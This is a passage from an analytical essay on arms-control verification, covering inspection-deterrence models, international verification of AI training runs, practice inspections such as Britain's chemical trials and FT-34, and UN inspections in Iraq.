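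Governments' reluctance to request inspections weakens deterrence. If they requested one in every ten cases of real cheating, and inspectors confirmed 30 per cent of those, a cheat would face a 3 per cent chance of exposure through inspection. The penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain from cheating to deter it. A strong right to inspect may therefore deter very little if nobody uses it, unless the potential cheat also fears exposure by spies, defectors or satellites.

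O'Neill shows that better monitoring can leave a government less sure that an alarm indicates a real violation. In his example, one indicator flags 30 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of innocent behaviour. A better one flags 76 per cent of violations and only 10 per cent of innocent behaviour. If both sides use their best strategies, the better indicator reduces the probability of cheating from 53 to 12 per cent. Yet when it signals a violation, the observing government should be only 50 per cent sure that one occurred, compared with 63 per cent under the worse indicator, because cheating is now so unlikely that a false alarm is just as plausible. A government that requests an inspection only when it is nearly certain of a violation may therefore wait longer with the better indicator.

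O'Neill also considers adding on-site checks to remote sensors, such as drilling for radioactivity wherever seismic instruments suggest a nuclear test. The combination removes almost all false accusations but may miss some real explosions, so it suits a cautious government. In a numerical example of such a change, the observer becomes slower to accuse and cheating rises slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, but both sides still prefer the new system.

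### When access becomes a threat

So far the host's secrets have been a nuisance to the inspector. Coe and Vaynman put them at the centre of their explanation for the rarity of arms control. In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches it, and the second state offers better terms in return for restraint. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the agreement holds if

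[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the largest reward the other state could offer. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than a punished one, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is what the cheat expects to lose. It forfeits the reward if it succeeds and reveals its new strength, or if it fails and the other state detects the work.

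Under the formula, the faster secret work is likely to succeed, the higher the chance of detection must be to sustain the agreement. With S at 10, G at 50 and k at 1, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough if each period of secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to almost 88 per cent.

If spies and satellites cannot provide enough monitoring to deter cheating, the host can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and detection would never need to be perfect. But real inspectors also see other things, and may learn where to aim missiles, which defences are weak or whom to recruit for a coup. Beyond some level of access,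 the watching state would gain more from exploiting what it had learned than from keeping the agreement. An agreement therefore requires enough monitoring to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that the host is no longer safe. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

Inspections must be more intrusive to detect activities that are small, quick and similar to civilian work, but states can accept less intrusion at sites that hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production needs large, distinctive plants, whereas a state could turn the material into weapons quickly at any of its military bases and pass the work off as conventional explosives testing. The second ban would therefore require far more intrusive inspections, in far more sensitive places.

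Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspections would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop relying on British protection. In the INF talks, after Washington dropped its demand to inspect anywhere, negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

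These records show that officials worried about espionage when they rejected inspections, but are weaker evidence that an agreement would have followed without that worry. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy because sufficiently intrusive monitoring is unsafe. The model assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of false alarms to make little difference, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

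### Does AI make the trade-off worse?

Daley accepts this account and argues that AI adds a feedback loop to it. To check that a training run stayed under a threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and how heavily the chips were used. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. The host also has to consider what a rival with better AI could extract from stored records years later. So the host restricts the data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, and more access increases the host's fear of what the data could reveal.

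Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. The physical form of the controlled technology also matters. Daley draws on a comparison in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) between missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or a weapon. He places AI clusters between the two because the buildings are easy to see, but the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden computations.

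The loop is plausible, but Daley offers no measurements of it, and it need not continue indefinitely. Under the deterrence condition, once detection is likely enough to make cheating unprofitable, further access adds no deterrence. Daley answers that politicians decide what counts as enough. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, and they made the assumptions most favourable to the evader. Panda and McKeon also regard politics as the main obstacle to strong verification, but they conclude that governments should avoid designing it around worst cases. If governments followed that advice, the loop would be much weaker.

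Shared danger could also make cheating less tempting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race that carries a significant risk of catastrophe for both sides. A state that defects from an agreement improves its chance of winning but brings the risk back for everyone. The most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest head start. The danger deters cheating only if both governments believe in it and do not consider victory worth the risk.

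The most direct reply to Daley is to collect less information, as the INF sensor did for missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, although both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out the other's spies. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the monitor has collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers this approach unproven against a hostile state.

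Engineers have begun to design equipment for the purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would tap the traffic entering and leaving a cluster and process it into a record that both sides could trust for later checks. The design is still schematic, and someone would have to determine from the record whether the computation was permitted. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. On that view, a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Disclosure would then be a smaller problem, because inspectors need to learn very little about a cluster's work to confirm that it is switched off.

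## What practice inspections showed

Deterrence depends on the chance that inspectors find a real violation, and practice inspections are the closest arms control comes to an experiment that could measure that chance. A government opens one of its own sites to a team that follows treaty rules, or a draft of them, while officials play the host. If the organisers have hidden a violation there, they can count how often teams find it. If they haven't, the exercise can still show whether a host can protect its secrets, but it can't show how good the team is at finding violations, because finding nothing is the correct result.

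### Britain's practice challenge inspections

While diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain ran six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years, finishing by mid-1990. Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, told Parliament that Britain wanted to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the talks (Hansard, 1990). Neither aim required anyone to hide a chemical weapon. Cooper, who was technical adviser to the British delegation, describes the trials in *Inspections on Request* (1990) and mentions no planted violation.

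The early trials went badly. Hosts conceded access a little at a time, and inspectors grew frustrated at having to argue for every room. When inspectors got into a building and found it empty, they usually became more suspicious and demanded more access. The hosts' caution therefore prolonged inspections they wanted to end quickly.

This experience led the British to invent random selective access, which they first used at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The host invited the team to pick any 20 per cent of the storage bunkers instead of bargaining over each one. The inspectors then waited while staff covered sensitive features inside the chosen bunkers, with checks to make sure nobody carried anything out. Some of the bunkers contained nuclear weapons. Cooper thinks portable equipment for examining a weapon's contents from outside would have made it simple to show that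 the payloads were not chemical, but the team had none.

The second trial took place at a site that designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The host divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors enter up to 20 per cent of them. Staff shrouded objects they considered too small to hold anything relevant to the convention. They divided the most sensitive zones into sub-zones and again let the inspectors choose a limited percentage to enter. One inspector was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team could not work out the building's purpose or what kinds and quantities of material were handled there. This is good evidence that managed access can protect secrets, although the account comes from the host's side.

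### Does a free choice rule out a violation?

Cooper goes further and concludes that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes precluded" the presence of chemical weapons items in any of them. The arithmetic of sampling doesn't support this. If a building has N zones, r of them contain a violation and inspectors enter n at random, the chance that they enter at least one illicit zone is

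1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n zones from N, and C(N − r, n) is the number of those choices that miss every illicit zone. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing the violation altogether. For a building with 40 zones, of which inspectors enter eight, the formula gives these results:

| Zones containing a violation | Chance that inspectors enter at least one |
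|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

A host that confined a violation to one zone would escape detection four times out of five. Inspectors would need to visit 36 of the 40 zones to have a 90 per cent chance of entering that one. If the violation occupied five zones, 14 visits would give the same chance of entering at least one of them. Random selection therefore works much better against a production line spread through a building than against a small store of shells.

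These figures also assume that inspectors recognise a violation once they are in the right zone. If shrouds and a lack of instruments meant that they recognised it only half the time, the chance of finding a single illicit zone would fall to 10 per cent. If zones were divided into sub-zones, and inspectors could enter one-fifth of the zones and one-fifth of the sub-zones within each, they would reach a violation confined to one sub-zone only 4 per cent of the time. The host draws all of these boundaries, so it has some control over its own risk of being caught.

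A clean result should therefore change an outsider's mind only a little. Suppose other states initially see a 30 per cent chance that the host is guilty, and a guilty host would offer the same random choice of zones as an innocent one. Inspecting eight of 40 zones and finding nothing illicit should lower their estimate to about 26 per cent if they are worried about a single illicit zone, and to about 12 per cent if they are worried about five.

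The case for random selective access is stronger if it rests on deterrence. A host planning a violation cannot know which zones inspectors will choose. Once they have chosen, checks at the doors make it hard to move anything. Under Avenhaus's condition, if a host that is caught loses its gain, raising the chance of detection from 20 to 69 per cent lowers the punishment needed for deterrence from four times the gain to less than half of it. A host that knows it will have to offer such a choice may decide not to cheat in that building, even though any one inspection would probably miss the evidence.

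But this uncertainty helps only while the evidence is still in the building. If the host of an undeclared site can empty the illicit zone in the days the convention allows before inspectors enter, it can let them choose freely among all 40 at no risk.

### Other trials under the chemical convention

Britain was the first country to try out challenge inspections, and others soon followed. According to a chronology published with Cooper's article, France held a trial in June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it described as not particularly sensitive, and concluded that it needed more trials. Canada tested inspection procedures at a pharmaceutical plant in Quebec, partly to learn how they would affect confidential business information. Britain and Germany reported on two joint practice challenge inspections in February 1991, and Britain reported on others at civil chemical plants that June.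 CBW Events' catalogue *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists both reports, which confirms that the trials took place, but it does not give their findings.

Britain was still running practice inspections in June 1999, including one at a defence site with OPCW inspectors and observers from other countries (Hansard, 1999). Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials by 2002, according to Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). The teams had only about ten members each, but a large military or chemical site might need three times as many.

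Tucker's proceedings record several ways in which these teams could have missed something. At a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a change of shift. Dozens of vehicles left at once, and the inspectors could check only the tankers and the large trucks carrying drums. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the team spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, so they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. At American military sites, hosts tended to make the opening briefing as uninformative as possible. John Walker, a British official, reported the opposite problem from trials in Britain, where inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful because they felt they were being led. Walker also reported that hosts had been able to offer some form of access to every building, however sensitive.

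These are useful observations about how inspections go wrong, but none gives a detection rate. The May 2002 workshop in Washington where Walker spoke could not provide one either, because its 28 experts from eight countries were talking through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex in a fictional state. In the scenario, the host let inspectors enter five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random by room number. All five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it, but was refused because it was not among the rooms selected.

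Under the sampling formula, the team had a one-in-three chance of entering the illicit room if there was only one, and a 57 per cent chance of entering at least one if there were two. Some participants thought the host had misused the method. Random selection works best for spaces that look alike from outside and serve the same purpose, such as rows of bunkers. In a laboratory, where rooms differ, it stops inspectors from using what they have noticed. Several participants preferred an "informed" selection, in which the team would walk through the building with the doors open before choosing its five rooms. The scenario did not specify whether the complex was making chemical weapons, so the inspectors' conclusions could not be marked right or wrong.

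### FT-34, a trial with planted fakes

An American exercise 35 years earlier did have correct answers against which to check the inspectors' conclusions. In the 1960s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each dismantle nuclear weapons in front of inspectors and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. U.S. officials ran a trial, Field Test FT-34, to find out whether the inspectors would be convinced and how many secrets they would learn. *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report on the trial, describes the results.

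From June to October 1967, 26 inspectors followed weapons through four American nuclear plants. Almost all were serving military officers, with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days of training for the test. The organisers mixed 40 real weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes and asked the inspectors to identify which were real. Teams had different levels of access. At the lowest level, inspectors could look at the outside of each weapon, weigh it and measure it, and each higher level added further methods.

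| What inspectors could use | Fakes correctly identified | Real weapons wrongly called fake | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| External view, weight and dimensions | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Also photographs, neutron counters and gamma-ray instruments | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| Also X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 112 |

Each batch held ten real weapons and eight fakes, so these rates imply that, at the lowest level, only about one in seven of the items that inspectors called fake really was. With X-rays, about nine in ten were. Opening the access doors and using Geiger counters improved detection by far the most and exposed only seven more classified items. X-rays added nine percentage points to the detection rate and exposed 52 more classified items, though some were repeats of secrets seen at another stage. Specialists later judged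 that the information X-rays added would be worth several times as much to a foreign government as what any lower level had added.

The rise in detection with access is believable, but the percentages depend heavily on how the organisers built the fakes. They designed one type to be detectable from the second level of access, another from the third, another from the fourth, and the last at no level. If the fakes had worked as planned, inspectors would have identified none of them at the first level, then 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Inspectors actually identified more than planned at the second level and fewer at the fourth. They also had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it, which reduced the number of fakes they reported.

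In a separate paper exercise, specialists who received full details of the weapons' disassembly classified every item correctly, although some were only 99 per cent sure that the real weapons would work properly. The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the dismantling process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. But staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, doubted in *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) that anyone could be certain without firing the weapons.

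FT-34 also tested whether inspectors could trust measurements made in the host's laboratory. They had to check the purity and composition of the uranium and plutonium from the weapons. In 187 of the 504 laboratory operations, technicians tampered with the result. For example, they adjusted a measuring instrument by remote control or swapped one chemical for another while the inspectors watched. The inspectors caught seven of the 187, or about 4 per cent, mostly because equipment broke down or laboratory staff made mistakes. In one case, they overheard a technician mention that somebody had changed a part of the instrument overnight. The organisers then brought in three professional scientists from the company that ran the laboratory, who detected none of the 12 operations rigged against them.

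The whole agreement would have depended on those laboratory measurements because, as the commission's staff noted, the government had decided that it did not matter whether the dismantled weapons were real as long as the agreed amount of uranium arrived. Specialists reviewing the test thought that a host could make uranium appear to contain about 5 per cent more of the weapons-usable isotope than it did, and that skilled analysts would probably notice anything larger. On the 60,000 kilograms that the United States had offered to transfer, a 5 per cent overstatement would have let a host keep back nearly three tonnes. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory. An inspector who relied on a data centre operator's own usage records would face the same problem as the officers in FT-34, since the operator would control both the computers and the instruments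 that measured them.

### Britain, Norway and the test-ban exercise

In 2007, Britain and Norway returned to warhead dismantlement to find out how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify it without learning how to build a bomb. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation, took part as an independent observer. In its report on the project, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) explain that the exercises were a way to try out ideas and see what worked, not contests to be won or lost.

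For visits to Norway in December 2008 and June 2009, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs of one type, and British officials played the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries had built a device that measured its radiation but showed only a green or red light, so inspectors could confirm the material was present without seeing the data. Before the exercises, Norwegian reviewers identified two ways to defeat such a device: removing some of the nuclear material from a real warhead, or building a dummy that gave off similar radiation. The trials tested whether the two sides could cooperate on the device's design and on access to the site, but did not measure how often inspectors would catch either trick.

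A third exercise, at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, was deliberately less friendly. According to *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012), the planners told the British host team to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help. The planners would consider the exercise a success if it fully explored how security affected the inspection, even if the Norwegian inspectors left dissatisfied.

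The host refused to release maps, supplied and operated all the equipment, and limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the weapon container, but the host counted time anywhere in the building, including the time everyone spent changing into protective clothing, which took up much of the visit.

The host agreed to let the inspectors choose at random the seals that would show whether anyone had opened the container. The inspectors picked two sets from the host's supply, took one away to dismantle and test, and left the other for use on the container. If the host could not predict which seals would go to the laboratory, it would risk being caught if it tampered with any of them. However, both sides lost sight of the second set at points between its selection and its use. A real host could have switched the seals then,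 and tests on the first set would not have revealed the switch.

The UK-Norway Initiative later acknowledged in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the inspectors could not identify the routes by which a host might divert nuclear material. The inspectors also left with an incomplete picture of the building and unanswered questions about whether the host could fake a radiation reading. Norway and Britain have since worked with King's College London on six student exercises to study what builds confidence in an inspection. They also tested an improved version of the device on real plutonium samples to estimate how often it would give a wrong answer in a laboratory. Those tests measured detection by an instrument, not by an inspection team facing a host that wants to deceive it.

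The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty held a five-week exercise in Jordan in November and December 2014, in which inspectors searched a large area of a fictional state for signs of an underground nuclear explosion. The organisers simulated the evidence the scenario called for. Such an exercise can show whether instruments, vehicles and people work together in the field. Estimating how often inspectors would reach the right conclusion would take many runs, some with evidence of an explosion and some without.

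FT-34 came closest to that design, but its detection rates apply only to inspectors who were standing next to the evidence and had been told to look for fakes, in a test where nearly half the weapons were fake. In all of these trials the organisers chose the site or search area, so none tested whether a government would have suspected the right place and sent inspectors there in time.

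## Iraq under two kinds of inspection

In Iraq, inspectors faced a real deception under two sets of rules. Until 1991, the IAEA saw only the buildings that Iraq had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, inspectors gained a legal right to enter any building in the country. The effect of this access is hard to isolate because defeat, sanctions and foreign intelligence came with the new rights, but the comparison is still better evidence of what access can achieve than a practice inspection is.

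### What the IAEA saw before the war

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared one nuclear site, the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited four facilities there twice a year: two research reactors, a small laboratory that made fuel, and a store. Together they took up little more than a quarter of the site.

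Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that inspectors before the war worked under heavy escort. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, also hid the rest of the site from them. Behind the banks was a new research area where, according to Perricos, Iraq did most of its secret development work. After the war, inspectors found 30 sites with nuclear activity, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002).

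In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA inspected Tuwaitha again and announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards, as Hansard records. Nothing found later suggests that this was false, but it did not cover the undeclared programme, which according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute 2004) had escaped detection for a decade. The declared uranium was also less safe than the announcement implied. Iraq later disclosed that it had tried to recover bomb-grade uranium from its reactor fuel, and visits six months apart might not have caught that in time.

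The agency could have sought a special inspection but did not. *Controlling the Bomb* (1993), a Heritage Foundation paper hostile to the agency, blames a fear of upsetting the consensus among member governments. Thorne's account suggests the simpler reason that the agency had press speculation but no hard information, and national governments held what little else existed. That explains why nobody asked to see a remote factory, but it is a weaker excuse at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre that inspectors visited regularly without seeing inside most of it. Baute believes that the later Additional Protocol would have stopped Iraq from using undeclared buildings there.

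### A right to go anywhere

In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

Inspectors could arrive without notice, visit several sites at once, demand records, interview staff, take samples and fly over the country. No state had to make an accusation first, and Iraq had no right to refuse. These powers went well beyond those of a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq accepted them after losing a war and while under an oil embargo, so they are a poor guide to what a government would agree to voluntarily.

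The first nuclear team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings that Iraq had stripped of equipment. At a second site, Tarmiya, Iraqi officials said the plant made transformers, but the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. They took photographs, and veterans of the American wartime bomb project later recognised the layout as that of a plant for calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb.

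Just after the team left, satellites or aircraft photographed Iraqis digging up the magnets, large discs buried outside Tuwaitha. A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, where guards refused to let it in. Iraq admitted the team three days later, but by then the magnets had gone. When intelligence located them again, the inspectors went to another camp without telling anyone where they were going. Guards refused them entry there too, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with their loads uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to FAS, an American scientists' organisation.

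On both occasions, Iraq broke its duty to admit inspectors and the team had good intelligence. The outcomes differed because of surprise. The chemical convention lets a host take up to five days to grant access, which is longer than Iraq would have needed to empty the first camp.

Within days of the chase, and under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September, again acting on intelligence, inspectors entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents about the design of a bomb, including a progress report on its components. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for four days because they refused to hand the documents back. By early 1994, Baute writes, the agency had nearly finished destroying or removing what it had found.

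UNSCOM and the IAEA moved from occasional missions to a permanent presence in Baghdad in August 1994. By October 1995, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), resident teams had made more than 450 missile inspections and 200 chemical ones, and had visited biological sites more than 150 times in six months. They had tagged equipment, put air samplers in chemical plants and installed over 40 cameras at missile facilities. In 1995 the cameras recorded Iraqi staff using machinery after UNSCOM had ordered them to stop, and Iraq had to destroy the machinery.

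Searching without a good lead was far less productive. *'Most complex' weapons inspection uncovers no violations* describes a month in which 85 inspectors visited more than 30 sites, with some using ground-penetrating radar from helicopters, and found no banned weapons. Inspectors searching this way cannot tell whether a country has no weapons or has hidden them elsewhere.

### The biological programme, before and after a defection

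Iraq told UNSCOM that its only military work on biology had been a small defensive project with ten staff. The deception worked for a time. CBW Events quotes a 1994 inspection report that concluded UNSCOM knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities.

Inspectors changed their minds later that year after comparing what Iraq had bought with what it could show them. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), published that April, reports their results. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said they were for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries, though the manufacturer guaranteed it for no more than five years. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally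 buy packs of a kilogram or less.

Inspectors found only 22 tonnes. Iraqi officials claimed that rioters had destroyed the other 17 after the war, along with the paperwork. The officials also produced delivery documents, which they later admitted they had "recreated".

Other evidence also suggested that Iraq had a biological weapons programme. Iraq said a plant called Al Hakam made animal feed, but its designers had fitted the animal house with filters suited to work on infectious agents, and no foreign contractor had visited. A supplier confirmed Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had made biological weapons agents.

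On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced two agents in quantity at Al Hakam but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. The inspectors had therefore exposed the programme and its main factory before the defection later that month. They did so by comparing suppliers' records with stocks, buildings and interviews. They also suspected that there were weapons but could not prove it.

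Three days after the declaration, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. The government blamed him for hiding information and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August officials admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August they directed UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to a farm where a locked chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents, mostly on the nuclear programme.

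Ekéus did not interview Kamel until 22 August. The defection had produced its most important results before Kamel told the inspectors anything, because the Iraqi government expected him to talk. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) shows that when Kamel said there had been very few biological warheads, Ekéus suggested the number 25 and Kamel agreed.

The new material also revealed mistakes in UNSCOM's earlier findings. In April UNSCOM had reported that it had essentially finished accounting for Iraq's missile programme, and that Iraq had failed to build complete missiles of its own. It now learned that Iraq had produced its own engines, and had hidden this by claiming to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83. Iraq had also said it made the nerve agent VX only on a laboratory scale, but UNSCOM concluded that production had been industrial.

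In its final account, the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. Its wrong conclusions had generally come from taking Iraq's declarations at face value. With the growth media, by contrast, inspectors could check the declaration against a figure from outside Iraq. Baute maintains that the IAEA had uncovered the broad extent of the nuclear programme well before 1995, although the defection added details and documents.

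### Obstruction and spying

Iraq obstructed inspectors throughout the inspections. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad operation to learn where teams would go next. Zanders, Hart and colleagues argue in *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) that a divided Security Council never managed a sustained response.

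Iraq in turn accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States and barred its American staff, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts. The accusation suited a government with something to hide, but it had some basis. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

Some overlap between inspection and espionage was unavoidable. Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had hidden two missile launchers and computer disks of nuclear information with the Special Guards, the force responsible for the president's security. An honest search for the launchers would also have taught inspectors how Saddam Hussein protected himself. Coe and Vaynman's model centres on this danger.

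The dispute reached a crisis over "presidential sites" that Iraq had declared off limits. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to these sites and that Iraq would receive advance notice. Zanders and colleagues regard this agreement as the effective end of UNSCOM because it gave up the principle of access to any site at any time. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, draws the lesson from past disarmament missions that inspectors struggle to recover rights they have given away.

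Iraq stopped cooperating that October. In December UNSCOM withdrew its staff hours before American and British air strikes, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which handled intelligence more cautiously. Governments could give UNMOVIC information, but according to the Washington Institute, UNMOVIC did not share its own data with them and let only its chairman and one other official see the intelligence it received.

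### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, removed the restrictions on presidential sites and threatened "serious consequences" if Iraq did not cooperate. Inspections began on 27 November and ended on 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 inspections by UNMOVIC at 411 sites, and 237 by the IAEA at 148.

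UNMOVIC found one significant violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which exceeded the range limit. By mid-March it had supervised the destruction of 61 of the missiles. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but that they needed more time.

Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, was more guarded. The inspections had not shortened the long list of weapons and materials that Iraq could not account for, but he warned that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that the missing items existed, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

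After the invasion, the United States controlled Iraq and sent the Iraq Survey Group, about 1,500 people, to find the weapons. Zanders and colleagues report that by October 2003 the group had found no chemical or biological weapons and no evidence of recent production. Inspectors could still have missed small things, since an employee told the group about a secret intelligence service laboratory inside a Baghdad public health building, emptied in December 2002. But Sellström notes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that a US commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons. ElBaradei's finding and Blix's warning both held up, though Blix had never declared Iraq free of weapons.

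### What access contributed

Access only partly explains what inspectors found in the 1990s. They had the same legal powers in July 1995 as in September, yet they learned far more about missiles and nerve agents in the few weeks after Kamel left than in the previous four years. Intelligence had led them to the magnets and the bomb documents, and foreign suppliers helped to expose the biological programme.

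But these leads would have been much less useful without access. Aerial photographs showed discs, but only inspectors on the ground could establish what they were. A supplier's invoice for growth media proved nothing until inspectors had counted what was left in the stores. Most of the big discoveries began with information from elsewhere, which inspectors then turned into evidence that Iraq found hard to deny. The main exception is Tarmiya, where the inspectors themselves noticed the odd electricity supply.

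Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to admit what inspectors had already made hard to deny. In May 1995 Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered to discuss biological weapons if UNSCOM and the IAEA would declare the other files closed, which Iraq hoped would lead to the end of the embargo. But sanctions alone did not get inspectors back into the country between 1998 and 2002. Iraq readmitted them only when the United States was threatening to invade. ElBaradei later credited "a combination of sanctions and inspections" with disarming Iraq. He was defending his own agency's record, but the sequence of events supports him if the threat of force is included.

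The threat of discovery may also have led Iraq to destroy weapons that inspectors never found. Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, and he told Ekéus's team not to underestimate its own effect. He was a defector with a reputation to rebuild, but the failure to find any weapons after 2003 makes his account more credible.

### Two opposite errors

Before 1991, the IAEA missed a large weapons programme in Iraq. In 2003, inspectors failed to persuade the governments that mattered most that Iraq's programmes had ended. Iraq had caused much of this later failure by destroying weapons in secret, in breach of Resolution 687, and then lying about the numbers. UNSCOM spent years digging up fragments to check Iraq's claims. By August 1998 it could account for at least 43 of 45 special warheads, but the following January it still listed 550 mustard shells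 and about 500 bombs as unaccounted for. The concern was reasonable, because a dozen mustard shells recovered in 1997 and 1998 still held agent at least 94 per cent pure.

In August 1998, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it had weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and inspectors would make serious mistakes if they had to prove its guilt. This is a strong argument for keeping the burden of proof on the host, but a host that has disarmed and destroyed the evidence may be unable to convince anyone. Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, adds that even a handful of missiles filled with VX or anthrax would have mattered militarily, so inspectors would have had to rule out very small stocks.

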